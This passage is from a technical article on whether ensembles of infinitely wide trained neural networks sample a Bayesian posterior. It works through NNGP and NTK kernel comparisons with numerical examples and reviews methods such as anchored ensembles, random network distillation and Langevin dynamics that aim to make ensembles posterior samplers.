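Now train on one point x′ with label y. The ensemble's mean at x is yΘ(x, x′)/Θ(x′, x′), and the posterior mean under P is yP(x, x′)/P(x′, x′). These agree for all inputs only if

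P(x, x′)/P(x′, x′) = Θ(x, x′)/Θ(x′, x′)

Rearranged, this is P(x, x′) = c(x′)Θ(x, x′), where c(x′) stands for P(x′, x′)/Θ(x′, x′). A kernel is symmetric, so exchanging the inputs gives P(x, x′) = c(x)Θ(x, x′) as well. Then c(x) = c(x′) whenever Θ(x, x′) is not zero. If a chain of inputs with nonzero Θ between neighbours connects any two inputs, c is the same number everywhere, and

P = cΘ

Giving the prior a nonzero mean m(x) does not make the distribution a posterior. For the means to match for every label, m(x) would have to equal m(x′)Θ(x, x′)/Θ(x′, x′) for every pair of inputs. Applying this equation from x to x′ and back shows that m(x) equals itself times a factor smaller than 1, so m must be zero.

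The only remaining candidate is thus the NTK prior, up to scale, and the scale has to come from the variance. Write a for Θ(x, x′)/Θ(x′, x′). Matching the variance at x requires

c[Θ(x, x) − aΘ(x, x′)] = K(x, x) − 2aK(x, x′) + a²K(x′, x′)

For the ReLU network with one hidden layer and inputs scaled so that K(x, x) = 1, c must be 0.47 for two inputs at right angles and 0.42 for two inputs at 60°. No single value of c satisfies both, so no GP prior fixed in advance reproduces this ensemble.

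The same reasoning shows that the only way to match all one-point datasets is for K to equal cΘ. Let D = K − cΘ be the difference between the kernels. If the posterior covariance between any two inputs x and x″ is to match after training on x′, then D has to satisfy

D(x, x″) = a(x)D(x′, x″) + a(x″)D(x, x′) − a(x)a(x″)D(x′, x′),

where a(x) is the previous a written as a function of x. The right-hand side combines only two functions, one of which is a(x), a multiple of Θ(x, x′). A nonzero D of this form spans a space of at most two dimensions, and that space contains the function Θ(·, x′). But x′ was arbitrary, so a fixed space of at most two dimensions would have to contain Θ(·, x′) for every x′. That is impossible if Θ is invertible on some set of three inputs, because the three corresponding functions are then linearly independent. Therefore D is zero.

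Lee and colleagues wrote "any probabilistic model", which also covers non-Gaussian priors. These fail too. Let f₁ and f₂ be the function's values at two inputs. Any prior with a joint density satisfies

p(f₁) p(f₂ | f₁) = p(f₂) p(f₁ | f₂)

For a prior to match the ensemble for every label, its conditional distributions of f₁ given f₂ and of f₂ given f₁ must both be Gaussian, with a mean proportional to the observed value and a constant variance. The logarithms of these distributions are quadratic in f₁ and f₂, and so is their difference, log p(f₁) − log p(f₂), so p(f₁) must also be Gaussian. The function's values at other inputs are jointly Gaussian given f₁, so the prior is Gaussian on all the inputs used in the argument above. That argument therefore applies, and the ensemble is not the posterior of any prior over functions fixed before seeing the data.

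### When the two kernels are proportional

If K is a multiple of Θ, then A(x) = B(x), the covariance simplifies as it did for the last layer, and fully trained networks are exact draws from the NNGP posterior. Lee and colleagues mention this exception in a footnote and give one example, a network with identity activations and no biases.

The recursion confirms this for the identity activation without biases, where φ′ = 1 and K^l = σ_w²K^(l−1). Two layers of weights give Θ² = K² + σ_w²K¹ = 2K², and each further layer adds one more copy of K, so a network with L hidden layers has Θ = (L + 1)K. With biases, however, K² = σ_w²K¹ + σ_b², so Θ² = 2K² − σ_b², which is not a multiple of K².

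This exception has little practical value. Without biases or a nonlinearity, the network can compute only linear functions of its input, however many layers it has. Its kernel is proportional to the inner product of x and x′, so K(X, X) is invertible only if there are no more training points than input dimensions. The ensemble then performs Bayesian linear regression on an underdetermined problem, which one could do directly without training any networks.

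### A prior for one set of inputs

The impossibility argument depends on comparing datasets with different training inputs X. If X is fixed and only the labels can vary, infinitely many priors have a posterior that is exactly the ensemble distribution.

Take any positive definite matrix C with one row and column per training point, and define

P_X(x, x′) = Σ_E(x, x′) + A(x) C A(x′)ᵀ

This is a valid kernel because it is a sum of two covariances. One can sample from the corresponding GP by drawing random values with covariance C at the training inputs, extending them to other inputs using the weights A(x), and adding an independent copy of the ensemble's random part.

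To find its posterior, recall that Σ_E is zero whenever one of its arguments is a training input, and that A(xᵢ) has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Therefore P_X(X, X) = C and P_X(x, X) = A(x)C. The noiseless conditioning formulas then give

mean: A(x)C C⁻¹Y = A(x)Y

covariance: Σ_E(x, x′) + A(x)CA(x′)ᵀ − A(x)C C⁻¹ CA(x′)ᵀ = Σ_E(x, x′)

These are the ensemble's mean and covariance for every set of labels. In the one-point example with C = 1, the prior variance is 1 at x₁ and 0.37 + 0.7² = 0.86 at x, with covariance 0.7. Conditioning on a label of 2 at x₁ gives mean 1.4 and variance 0.86 − 0.49 = 0.37 at x, which match the ensemble's.

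Lee and colleagues' statement is therefore too strong when applied to a single training set. The construction is also less circular than choosing the trained networks' distribution as the prior, since it never uses the labels. Regression models usually treat the inputs as given, which raises the question of what is wrong with a prior that depends on them.

Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen (2005), in *A Unifying View of Sparse Approximate Gaussian Process Regression*, addressed a similar question about fast approximations to GP regression. For each approximation, they worked out the "effective prior" under which it would be exact. They point out that in a strict Bayesian formalism the covariance function should not depend on the data, although its value at a pair of inputs depends on those inputs. One of the approximations assigns different covariances to the same function values depending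 on whether they belong to training or test points, and they conclude that it does not correspond exactly to a Gaussian process.

P_X is a proper Gaussian process for any one X, so it avoids that inconsistency, but the process changes with X. The prior covariance at an input x depends on whether x will later appear in the training set, even though the decision to collect a label at x gives no information about the function's value there. For two inputs, one can sometimes choose C so that the prior is the same whichever of them is the training point. This can't work in general, because the scale the ReLU network requires is different for inputs at 60° and at 90°.

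The problem becomes practical when data arrive in stages. Suppose an ensemble has trained on x₁, and we then obtain a label at x₂. If the first ensemble really represented our beliefs, Bayes' rule would tell us to condition its distribution on the new label. For each unit by which the label exceeded the ensemble's mean at x₂, the mean at x would rise by

Σ₁(x, x₂)/Σ₁(x₂, x₂),

where Σ₁ is the covariance of the ensemble trained on x₁. Training on both points instead raises the mean by

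Θ₁(x, x₂)/Θ₁(x₂, x₂), with Θ₁(x, x′) = Θ(x, x′) − Θ(x, x₁)Θ(x₁, x′)/Θ(x₁, x₁)

For the ReLU network with x₁ and x₂ at right angles and x halfway between them, the first ratio is 0.58 and the second is 0.55. The difference is small, but the ratios would be equal for a posterior from a fixed prior, because conditioning on the points one after another gives the same result as conditioning on them together. Each new training input requires a new P_X, chosen without regard to the earlier one.

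The freedom in C is another sign that P_X does not describe beliefs anyone held beforehand. Under this prior, the labels have a Gaussian distribution with covariance C, which can be any positive definite matrix. Lyle and colleagues describe the marginal likelihood, the probability a model assigns to the observed labels, as a principled tool for choosing between models. But changing C can raise or lower the marginal likelihood without changing any of the ensemble's predictions. Empirical Bayes methods also fit parts of the prior to the data, but P_X goes further than fitting a few parameters, because it is built from the trained ensemble's covariance and then gives that same covariance as the result.

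## How far is the ensemble from the posterior, and in which direction?

The trained networks do not sample a posterior, but the mismatch might be too small to matter. We can measure it against two natural posteriors: the NNGP posterior, whose prior kernel is K, and the NTK posterior, whose prior kernel is Θ. With noiseless labels, the ensemble's spread is at least that of the NNGP posterior and at most that of the NTK posterior.

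### Between two posteriors

Write Σ_K for the covariance of the NNGP posterior, Σ_Θ for that of the NTK posterior and Σ_E, as before, for that of the ensemble. He and colleagues proved that

Σ_K ≤ Σ_E ≤ Σ_Θ

For covariance functions, "≤" means that the larger minus the smaller is itself a valid covariance function. The same order therefore holds for the variance at any single input and for the variance of any weighted sum of outputs, such as the difference between the predictions at two inputs.

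The random part of a trained network is the error made when the weights A(x), built from Θ, predict f₀(x) from f₀(X). The best weights for this prediction are B(x), built from K in the same way. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) describes a GP's posterior variance as the squared distance between the value at x and its best linear approximation from the training values. The NNGP posterior variance is therefore the smallest error variance that any weights can achieve, so the ensemble, which uses A(x), cannot have a lower variance.

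To find the excess, split the ensemble's error in two:

f₀(x) − A(x)f₀(X) = [f₀(x) − B(x)f₀(X)] + [B(x) − A(x)]f₀(X)

The error of the best prediction is independent of f₀(X), so the covariances of the two parts add. With U(x) = B(x) − A(x),

Σ_E(x, x′) = Σ_K(x, x′) + U(x) K(X, X) U(x′)ᵀ

The added term is a covariance, which proves the lower half of the ordering. The NNGP posterior mean is B(x)Y and the ensemble mean is A(x)Y, so the gap between them is U(x)Y. The ensemble's extra variance at x equals the average square of this gap when the labels are drawn from the NNGP prior.

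The upper half follows from considering g(x) − A(x)g(X) for a random function g. If g has covariance K, this expression has the ensemble's covariance, Σ_E. If g has covariance Θ, then A(x) contains the best linear weights for predicting g(x) from g(X), so the expression is the prediction error and has the NTK posterior's covariance, Σ_Θ. The covariance of the expression is linear in the kernel of g, so Σ_Θ − Σ_E is its covariance when g has kernel Θ − K. Such a g exists because Θ − K is the earlier layers' contribution to the NTK and is positive definite. The difference Σ_Θ − Σ_E is therefore also a covariance.

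A version with observation noise also holds if each member trains on freshly perturbed labels and is penalized for moving its weights. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting uncertainty as more conservative than Bayesian inference on the last layer but less conservative than the NTK posterior.

### A network with one hidden layer

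The ordering doesn't say how wide the gaps are. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, give both kernels in closed form. For two inputs of length 1 at an angle φ, they are

K = [sin φ + (π − φ) cos φ]/π

Θ = K + (π − φ) cos φ/π

At φ = 0 these equal 1 and 2, so the NTK prior has twice the variance of the NNGP prior.

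Put one training point at x₁ with label 1, and predict at an input x that is 60° away. There K = 0.609 and Θ = 0.942. The NNGP posterior has mean 0.609 and variance 1 − 0.609² = 0.629. The ensemble's weight is A = 0.942/2 = 0.471, which is also its mean, and its variance is

1 − 2 × 0.471 × 0.609 + 0.471² = 0.648

The excess over the NNGP posterior is 0.019, which matches the formula's value of (0.609 − 0.471)². The NTK posterior has the same mean as the ensemble, but its variance is 2 − 0.942²/2 = 1.556.

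The same calculation at other angles gives:

| Angle | Mean: ensemble and NTK posterior | Mean: NNGP posterior | Variance: NNGP posterior | Variance: ensemble | Variance: NTK posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.982 | 0.996 | 0.0075 | 0.0076 | 0.0698 |
| 60° | 0.471 | 0.609 | 0.629 | 0.648 | 1.556 |
| 90° | 0.159 | 0.318 | 0.899 | 0.924 | 1.949 |
| 135° | −0.064 | 0.048 | 0.998 | 1.010 | 1.992 |

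In this example, the ensemble's variance exceeds the NNGP posterior's by at most about 3%, or 1.5% in standard deviation. An ensemble needs more than 2,000 members before the sampling error in its standard deviation is that small. The means differ more. At 90° the ensemble's mean is half the NNGP posterior's, and at 135° it has the opposite sign. These figures come from one training point and a shallow network, so 3% is not a general bound, and the difference was noticeable in the deeper networks that Lee and colleagues trained.

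At 135°, training has slightly increased the variance across networks, which was 1 before training. Conditioning a GP on data can never increase its variance. The increase happens here because Θ is negative at this angle while K is still positive. A network that starts too low at x₁ probably starts a little low at x as well, but raising its output at x₁ pushes its output at x further down.

### Scale and shape

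The distance to the NTK posterior is much larger, partly because the two prior variances differ by a factor of two. Multiplying a prior kernel by a constant multiplies the noiseless posterior variance by the same constant and leaves the mean unchanged. Using Θ/2 as the prior kernel gives both priors variance 1 and lowers the NTK posterior variance at 60° from 1.556 to 0.778. The gap to the ensemble variance then falls from 0.908 to 0.130, and this remainder comes from the different shapes of the two kernels. At 90°, the gap falls from 1.025 to 0.051.

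In deeper networks the factor is larger still, but its size is hard to interpret because gradient descent does not fix the scale of Θ. Doubling Θ has the same effect on training as doubling the learning rate, and neither changes the final trained network. In their classification experiments, He and colleagues treat the scale as a hyperparameter. They multiply the targets by a constant, which is equivalent to dividing the prior variance by the constant's square, and report that larger constants tend to give more confident predictions.

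As the impossibility argument showed, no single scale makes the NTK posterior match the ensemble. The factor needed to match the variances already differed between 90° and 60°, and at 5° it is only 0.110. The mismatch in shape therefore matters most close to the data, where the NTK posterior's variance, even when halved, is still over four times the ensemble's.

A second training point widens the gap. Halfway between two training points 10° apart, the ensemble and the NNGP posterior both have a variance of about 0.00014, while the halved NTK posterior has a variance of 0.014, about a hundred times as much. The corresponding standard deviations are 0.012 and 0.12.

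The reason is that functions drawn from the two priors differ in smoothness. For small angles, K is approximately 1 − φ²/2, and Θ/2 is approximately 1 − φ/(2π). Under the NNGP prior, the typical change in the function between nearby inputs is proportional to the angle between them, as for a function with a well-defined slope. Under the NTK prior, it is proportional to the square root of the angle, as for a random walk, so the function can change a lot between two neighbouring training points. Bietti and Mairal attribute this roughness to jumps in the gradients with respect to the first layer's weights when a ReLU unit switches on or off. They also show that on the unit sphere in p dimensions, the variance of a component of frequency k falls off like k⁻ᵖ under Θ and at least as fast as k⁻ᵖ⁻² under K.

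Once the scales match, even the order of the variances can change. At 135° the halved NTK posterior has variance 0.996, less than the ensemble's 1.010 and slightly less than the NNGP posterior's 0.998. He and colleagues' upper bound relies on Θ − K being positive definite. Θ/2 − K is not positive definite, because it is zero whenever its two inputs are the same but nonzero for some pairs of different inputs, and a covariance function with zero variance at every input must be zero everywhere.

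### Which posterior is the reference?

Researchers disagree about whether the NNGP posterior or the NTK posterior should be called the Bayesian posterior. Lee and colleagues describe the NNGP posterior as the result of "exact Bayesian inference in an infinitely wide neural network". *Thompson Sampling in Function Spaces via Neural Operators* (2025) describes it the same way and cautions against confusing the NNGP kernel with the NTK. Zanger and colleagues, however, call the NTK posterior the "exact Bayesian posterior predictive distribution of a neural network" in the same limit.

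The NNGP and NTK posteriors are both exact, but for different models. If the model is the network itself, with the Gaussian distribution of its initial weights as the prior, then the theorem by Hron and colleagues gives the NNGP posterior, and Zanger and colleagues' wording is misleading. The NTK posterior is the posterior of the linear model whose features are the network's gradients at initialisation.

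That linear model is still useful because its posterior mean is exactly the ensemble's mean, so it gives a Bayesian account of the predictions that fully trained networks make on average. He et al. object to the obvious way of sampling the NNGP posterior, training only the last layer, because it reduces the earlier layers to random feature extractors.

The NTK prior is hard to interpret as a statement of belief because it depends on how the network is trained, and it would be strange for a person's uncertainty about an unknown function to depend on a learning rate. If the hidden layer's learning rate is a tenth of the output layer's, the kernel that governs training becomes K + (Θ − K)/10, and the corresponding posterior variance at 60° drops from 1.556 to 0.725. The ensemble's variance drops only from 0.648 to 0.630.

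Whether the ensemble is overconfident depends on the choice of reference posterior. If the unknown function is a draw from the NNGP prior, the ensemble mean's expected squared error at 60° is 0.648, which equals the ensemble's variance. The ensemble therefore doesn't understate its error, though the NNGP posterior mean is slightly more accurate, with an expected squared error of 0.629. If the function is instead a draw from the NTK prior, the ensemble mean's expected squared error is 1.556, and the ensemble's variance is too small by a factor of 2.4. With the halved NTK prior, the factor is only 1.2. The covariance ordering alone therefore can't show that deep ensembles are overconfident, since the same theorem implies that they are slightly underconfident relative to the NNGP posterior.

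### When neither prior is right

These comparisons assume that one of the two priors describes the functions we will encounter, but there is no particular reason it should. People choose architectures because they train well, and the architecture determines the kernels. He et al. acknowledge that nobody can say in general when the NTK posterior's more conservative predictions will help, because in practice the models are always misspecified.

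In the 60° example, suppose the true functions have mean zero and variance 1 at each input, but a correlation r between x₁ and x that neither prior gets right. A prediction that multiplies the label by a weight a then has an expected squared error of 1 − 2ar + a². If r = 0.2, this error is 1.13 for the NNGP posterior mean and 1.03 for the ensemble mean, so the ensemble predicts better than exact Bayesian inference with the wrong prior. Their stated variances, 0.629 and 0.648, are far too small. The NTK posterior's variance of 1.556 is too large, though half of it, 0.778, would be too small. If r = 0.9, the errors fall to 0.27 and 0.37, and all of these variances are too large.

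Posterior variance can also be interpreted without random functions. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* shows that, with noiseless data, its square root at x is the largest error kernel regression can make there on any function whose norm is at most 1. The norm measures a function's size and roughness, but it depends on the kernel, so this interpretation still requires choosing between K and Θ. Bietti and Mairal find that the norm for Θ is finite for a larger class of functions than the norm for K. For an even function on the sphere in p dimensions, p/2 bounded derivatives are enough, compared with p/2 + 1 for K.

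None of these variances depends on the labels, so they stay the same even when the labels show that a prior is wrong. A label of 10 at x₁ would be ten standard deviations from zero under the NNGP prior and about seven under the NTK prior, which is strong evidence that the scales of both priors are too small.

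## Can training be changed so that the ensemble samples a posterior?

Each ensemble member starts from a function with covariance K, and training corrects that function using the kernel Θ. For the trained members to be posterior samples, the starting covariance and the correction must use the same kernel. A method can either give the starting function covariance Θ or change training so that the correction uses K. Training only the last layer makes the correction use K but leaves every other layer at its random initial values. Several proposed methods train the whole network, and they imply different priors.

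### Randomised priors and anchored ensembles

The earliest of these methods address noise in the labels, not the mismatch between kernels. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) gave each ensemble member a second network with fixed random weights and added its output to that of the trainable network, so that agents learning by trial and error would explore where they were uncertain. They justified this with the linear-model result described earlier, in which each member fits freshly perturbed labels while a penalty keeps its weights close to a random draw. In a linear model, adding the outputs of two networks is the same as adding their weights, so penalising the size of the trainable weights penalises the distance between the combined weights and the fixed random draw.

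Pearce, Zaki and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, penalise that distance directly. In their anchored ensembles, each member has its own anchor, a set of weights drawn from the prior, and a penalty pulls the trained weights towards it. *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021) writes the loss for N training points as

(1/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ, θ))² + (1/N) Σⱼ (σ²/λⱼ)(θⱼ − θⱼᵃⁿᶜ)²

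where λⱼ is the prior variance of weight j. The labels in this loss carry no added noise, and that matters. Suppose the model is a single weight w with prior variance 1, and we observe w once with noise of variance 0.25. Minimising the loss gives w = 0.8y + 0.2wᵃⁿᶜ, which varies between members with variance 0.04. The posterior variance is 0.2. Perturbing the label for each member adds 0.8² × 0.25 = 0.16 and makes up the difference exactly. According to *Which Model to Trust* (2021), which used anchored ensembles in reinforcement learning, Pearce and colleagues prove that their method samples the true posterior under two conditions, which neural networks only partly meet.

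Even with noisy labels, the mismatch between K and Θ remains in an infinitely wide network. If the penalty pulls towards the initial weights, a trained member is

f∞(x) = f₀(x) + A_σ(x)(Y + ε − f₀(X)), with A_σ(x) = Θ(x, X)(Θ(X, X) + σ²I)⁻¹

where ε is the noise added to the labels. The variance across members is therefore

K(x, x) − 2A_σ(x)K(X, x) + A_σ(x)(K(X, X) + σ²I)A_σ(x)ᵀ

If K were equal to Θ, this would reduce to the posterior variance with observation noise. For the ReLU network with one hidden layer from the earlier example, with a training point 60° from x and σ² = 0.25, the ensemble's variance is 0.709, while the NNGP posterior's is 0.703 and the NTK posterior's is 1.605. The added noise changes all three variances but does not make the ensemble match either posterior.

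The formula also depends on where the anchor is. Pearce et al. initialise each network independently of its anchor. Two independent draws of p standard Gaussian weights are about √(2p) apart, but training in the kernel regime moves the weights a total distance that stays bounded as the network widens. A network that travels all the way to an independent anchor may therefore leave the region where the linear approximation holds. He et al. anchor at the initial weights for this reason, which also avoids storing another set of weights.

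### Adding the missing variance

He and colleagues build their untrainable random function, which supplies the missing covariance Θ − K, from the network's own gradients. For each member the procedure is:

1. Add fresh noise of variance σ² to the training labels.
2. Draw the initial weights θ₀ and, independently from the same distribution, a second set θ̃.
3. Set the last layer's weights in θ̃ to zero and call the result θ*.
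4. Compute δ(x) = ⟨∇_θ f(x, θ₀), θ*⟩, which stays fixed from then on.
5. Train θ so that f(x, θ) + δ(x) fits the noisy labels, with a penalty on the distance from θ₀.

For noiseless labels, one leaves out the added noise and the penalty.

Once θ₀ is fixed, δ is a linear function of independent standard Gaussian weights. Its covariance is the inner product of the gradients with respect to all layers but the last, because θ* is zero in the last layer. In a wide network, this inner product converges to Θ − K regardless of the draw of θ₀. In this limit, the distribution of δ does not depend on θ₀, so δ is independent of f₀, and f₀ + δ has covariance K + (Θ − K) = Θ.

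Since δ contains no trainable weights, adding it does not affect the gradients used in training. The corrections still use A(x), but the initial function now has covariance Θ. Replacing K with Θ in the ensemble covariance formula simplifies it just as in last-layer training, and each member is an exact draw from the NTK posterior.

The member that started at 1 at x₁ and 0.6 at x, with A(x) = 0.7 and a label of 2, ended at 1.3 at x without δ. If δ is −0.5 at x₁ and 0.4 at x, the output with δ added starts at 0.5 and 1.0. It must rise by 1.5 at x₁ to reach the label, so it rises by 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 at x and ends there at 2.05. Over many members, these shifts add variance without changing the mean. In the noiseless 60° example, δ adds 0.908 to the ensemble's variance, raising it from 0.648 to the NTK posterior's 1.556.

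He and colleagues also describe a version that trains the linearised network. Each member is then an exact sample from a posterior at any width, although the prior's kernel is the finite network's random Θ̂ rather than the limit Θ. For the ordinary network, the samples are exact only in the infinite-width limit.

The expression for δ(x) is a Jacobian-vector product, which software can compute without forming the full gradient, using about as much computation as three ordinary forward passes. During training, one can compute it once per training input and store it. Predicting at a new input requires computing the product again, and each member needs three sets of weights instead of one. He and colleagues call the overhead negligible for a fixed training set and suggest distilling the finished ensemble into a faster network where speed matters.

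### What the added variance does in practice

In their toy regression, He and colleagues trained 20 networks on 20 noisy points, in two clusters, from the curve y = x sin x. The networks had two hidden layers of 512 units. The modified ensemble matched the exact NTK posterior in mean and spread. Randomised priors gave a similar mean but a narrower spread, and ordinary ensembles were also more confident than the NTK posterior. Away from the data, the narrower intervals were overconfident for this curve. The NNGP posterior was overconfident there too, so the result supports a wider prior on this problem but does not show whether the prediction is Bayesian. In small ensembles, the extra random functions added by the modification made the average prediction noisier.

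A larger test used records of flight delays in date order. Ensembles of five networks trained on the first 700,000 flights of 2008, then predicted blocks of 100,000 flights from later and later in the year. The modified ensembles did slightly worse than ordinary ones where conditions had changed little since the training period, and better where conditions had changed more. On all the test blocks combined, the modified ensembles had lower error at every confidence threshold. However, the networks learned the noise variance during training, and the posterior result assumes that it is fixed. The test also didn't include an ordinary ensemble with its spread scaled up, so the gain might come from wider intervals in general rather than from sampling a posterior.

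The image experiments treated classification as regression on the class labels, then rescaled the outputs into probabilities. Each ensemble had ten small networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The test set also included NotMNIST, images of letters for which every predicted digit is wrong. The modified ensembles made about 0.2% more errors on the digits. Among predictions with more than 60% confidence on the combined test set, their error was over 15% lower than any other method's, because they were much less confident about the letters.

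This advantage disappeared on the harder task of training on CIFAR-10 photographs and testing on both CIFAR-10 and street-view house numbers. The modified ensembles were among the most accurate on CIFAR-10, but the curves of error against confidence showed no clear difference between methods. He and colleagues had tuned the scale of the training targets separately for each method. When they used one untuned scale for all of them, the modified ensembles became slightly worse on CIFAR-10 and better at recognising that images were unfamiliar. The choice of scale could therefore reverse the comparison, so it is hard to attribute either result to the kernel's shape.

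In their published comments, the paper's NeurIPS reviewers disagreed about what the method had achieved. One could not see what an ensemble gains from a posterior interpretation, while another thought it important that the paper had settled whether standard ensembles have one. A third asked why anyone would train many networks to imitate a GP when they could compute the GP directly. That question is reasonable for small datasets, but exact GP regression takes time proportional to the cube of the number of training points, and some architectures have no convenient formula for Θ.

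### A penalty for noise and a choice of prior mean

He and colleagues assumed that a wide network still behaves linearly when a penalty holds it near its initial weights. The existing proofs did not cover this case, because they relied on the training error decaying to zero, and the penalty prevents that. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026), in *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization*, supplied a proof for the loss

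½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ, θ) − yᵢ)² + ½β|θ − θ₀|²

They show that the gradient of the whole loss decays exponentially instead. The weights therefore move only a bounded distance, and the gap between the network and its linearisation is at most of order (log n)ᶜ/√n, where n is the width and c is a constant. When β > 0, the result no longer requires the smallest eigenvalue of Θ to be positive.

The penalty has the same effect on the mean as observation noise. Let J be the matrix of gradients at the training inputs, so that JJᵀ = Θ(X, X). Setting the gradient of the linearised loss to zero gives

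θ − θ₀ = Jᵀ(Θ(X, X) + βI)⁻¹(Y − f₀(X))

and the trained function is

f∞(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X)(Θ(X, X) + βI)⁻¹(Y − f₀(X))

Averaged over initialisations, this is the NTK posterior mean for observation noise of variance β.

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues say that the covariance across initialisations is still not a posterior covariance. The members all train on the same labels, so label noise adds nothing to the variance between them. In the 60° example with β = 0.25, the ensemble's variance is 0.665, below the NNGP posterior's 0.703. At the training point, it is 0.012, compared with 0.2 for the NNGP posterior. An ensemble that uses the penalty without perturbing the labels can therefore have a lower variance than either posterior, which could not happen with noiseless labels.

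If only the mean is needed, a single network is enough. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues define a shifted network,

f̃(x, θ) = f(x, θ) − f(x, θ₀) + m(x),

where m is any function the user chooses. It starts at m(x) and has the same gradients as the original network. In the infinite-width limit it ends at

m(x) + Θ(x, X)(Θ(X, X) + βI)⁻¹(Y − m(X)),

which is the NTK posterior mean for a prior with mean m. The result does not depend on the initial weights, so the disagreement between shifted networks is zero. The user has to store a second copy of the weights and run the initial network alongside the trained one.

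The freedom to choose m can be useful. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues trained a network on one synthetic regression task and used its predictions as the prior mean for a related task. This gave lower test error on the second task than training from scratch, especially with 20 or fewer training points. In other experiments on synthetic data and three standard regression datasets, they confirmed that trained networks get closer to their linearisations as width increases.

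A shifted network can also produce posterior samples if m is random. Each member gets its own m, drawn from a GP with kernel Θ, and is trained with β = σ² on labels perturbed by noise of variance σ². By Matheron's rule, each trained member is then a sample from the NTK posterior. He et al. give essentially this construction as an alternative to δ. They compute m with the same Jacobian-vector product as δ but without setting the last layer to zero, so m has covariance Θ and replaces f₀ entirely.

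### Random network distillation

Reinforcement-learning researchers often measure uncertainty with random network distillation, which takes less compute than an ensemble. The method trains a predictor network u to match the output of a fixed random network g at the training inputs, without using the labels. The squared difference between u and g at a new input measures how unfamiliar that input is.

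Even so, Zanger and colleagues show that in the infinite-width limit it measures the variance of a deep ensemble. The trained predictor's error is

u∞(x) − g(x) = [u₀(x) − g(x)] − A(x)[u₀(X) − g(X)]

This is the random part of an ensemble member, with u₀ − g in place of f₀. If both networks have the same architecture and independent random weights, u₀ − g has covariance 2K, so the error has covariance 2Σ_E and the ensemble variance is half the expected squared error. In the noiseless 60° example, the expected squared error is 1.296 and the ensemble variance is 0.648. One equation in the paper omits the factor of ½, but the argument after it and the paper's main theorem both include it.

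A single squared error is a very noisy estimate, so practitioners usually give both networks many outputs and average over them. The outputs share their hidden layers, but at infinite width they are statistically independent. Half the mean squared error of M outputs then has the same distribution as the sample variance of an ensemble of M + 1 networks, so one pair of networks can replace a large ensemble in this limit. At finite width, the shared features can change during training, and the outputs are only approximately independent.

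The predictor has the same kernel mismatch as an ensemble, and He and colleagues' random function corrects it too. Zanger and colleagues use this function in place of the target g, building it from the predictor's initial gradients and a second set of weights with a zero last layer. The target then has covariance Θ − K, so the initial error has covariance K + (Θ − K) = Θ. After training, the error is a draw from the NTK posterior with its mean removed, and the factor of ½ is no longer needed. Adding the error at one output to an estimate of the posterior mean gives a posterior sample, so M outputs give M independent samples. A shifted network with m = 0 could supply the mean, so two training runs would replace an ensemble of any size.

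In a small numerical test, Zanger and colleagues trained two-layer networks on ten points in three dimensions and compared the variance of 512 independent networks with the errors of a single distillation model with 512 outputs. The average gap fell sharply as the networks got wider, in both the standard and the modified version. The theory assumes a fixed training set, so it does not cover a reinforcement learning agent that keeps collecting new data.

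### Sampling around a trained network

All the methods so far use gradients at the initial weights, where the network has learned nothing. Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, train one network in the usual way and linearise it around its final weights θ̂:

f̃(x, θ) = f(x, θ̂) + ⟨∇_θ f(x, θ̂), θ − θ̂⟩

Each member of the ensemble is one of these linear models. It starts at θ̂ with Gaussian noise of variance γ² added to every weight, and gradient descent then refits it to the training data.

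The kernels match automatically because the same gradients determine both the covariance of the random starting function and how training corrects that function. The covariance is γ²Θ̂, where Θ̂ is now the NTK at the trained weights. For squared error, each member is an exact draw from the posterior of a GP with kernel γ²Θ̂ and the trained network as its prior mean. This holds at any width, as long as the linear model can fit every label and the gradients at the training inputs are linearly independent.

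Most of the computing time goes into training the original network. On Protein, a standard regression dataset, sampling took 1.4 seconds, while training a deep ensemble took 1,015. The sampling method had a root-mean-square error of 0.62, compared with 0.74 for the ensemble. For a small convolutional network on MNIST, training took 257 seconds and sampling another 106, while the deep ensemble took 2,845. The two methods were about equally good at telling the digits from unfamiliar images. When the networks were trained on pictures of clothing instead, the sampling method was somewhat better at detecting unfamiliar images but slightly less accurate at classifying the clothing. The posterior result does not apply to these classifiers because they used the cross-entropy loss.

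The result is a posterior only if one accepts a prior that depends on the labels. The prior's mean is a function already fitted to the data, and its kernel contains whatever features the network learned from them. Wilson and colleagues present the absence of an artificial prior as an advantage over related methods, but the Gaussian noise around θ̂ acts as one, and γ sets its scale. Since γ only multiplies the variance, users can choose it after sampling without retraining.

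A learned kernel has one advantage over any fixed kernel, because the labels shape Θ̂ and so can affect the uncertainty. *AdaptNTK* (2026) uses the same kind of kernel to choose new training data for neural network potentials, which predict the energies of arrangements of atoms. It calculates the GP variance directly from the trained network's gradients instead of sampling.

### Noise during training

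The remaining approach changes the optimiser and leaves the network's output alone. Langevin dynamics adds random noise to every step of gradient descent. Avidan, Li and Sompolinsky (2023), in *Connecting NTK and NNGP*, study its continuous-time version with weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. The loss is

E(θ) = ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ, θ) − yᵢ)² + (T/2s²)|θ|²

The temperature T sets the strength of the noise, and s² is a variance that the user chooses. After a long enough time, the probability of finding the weights at θ is proportional to

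exp(−E(θ)/T) = exp(−Σᵢ (f(xᵢ, θ) − yᵢ)²/2T) × exp(−|θ|²/2s²)

The first factor is the likelihood for observation noise of variance T, and the second is a Gaussian prior with variance s² for each weight. Their product is proportional to the network's Bayesian posterior at any width. In the infinite-width limit, independent long runs therefore give draws from the NNGP posterior, even though training updates every layer.

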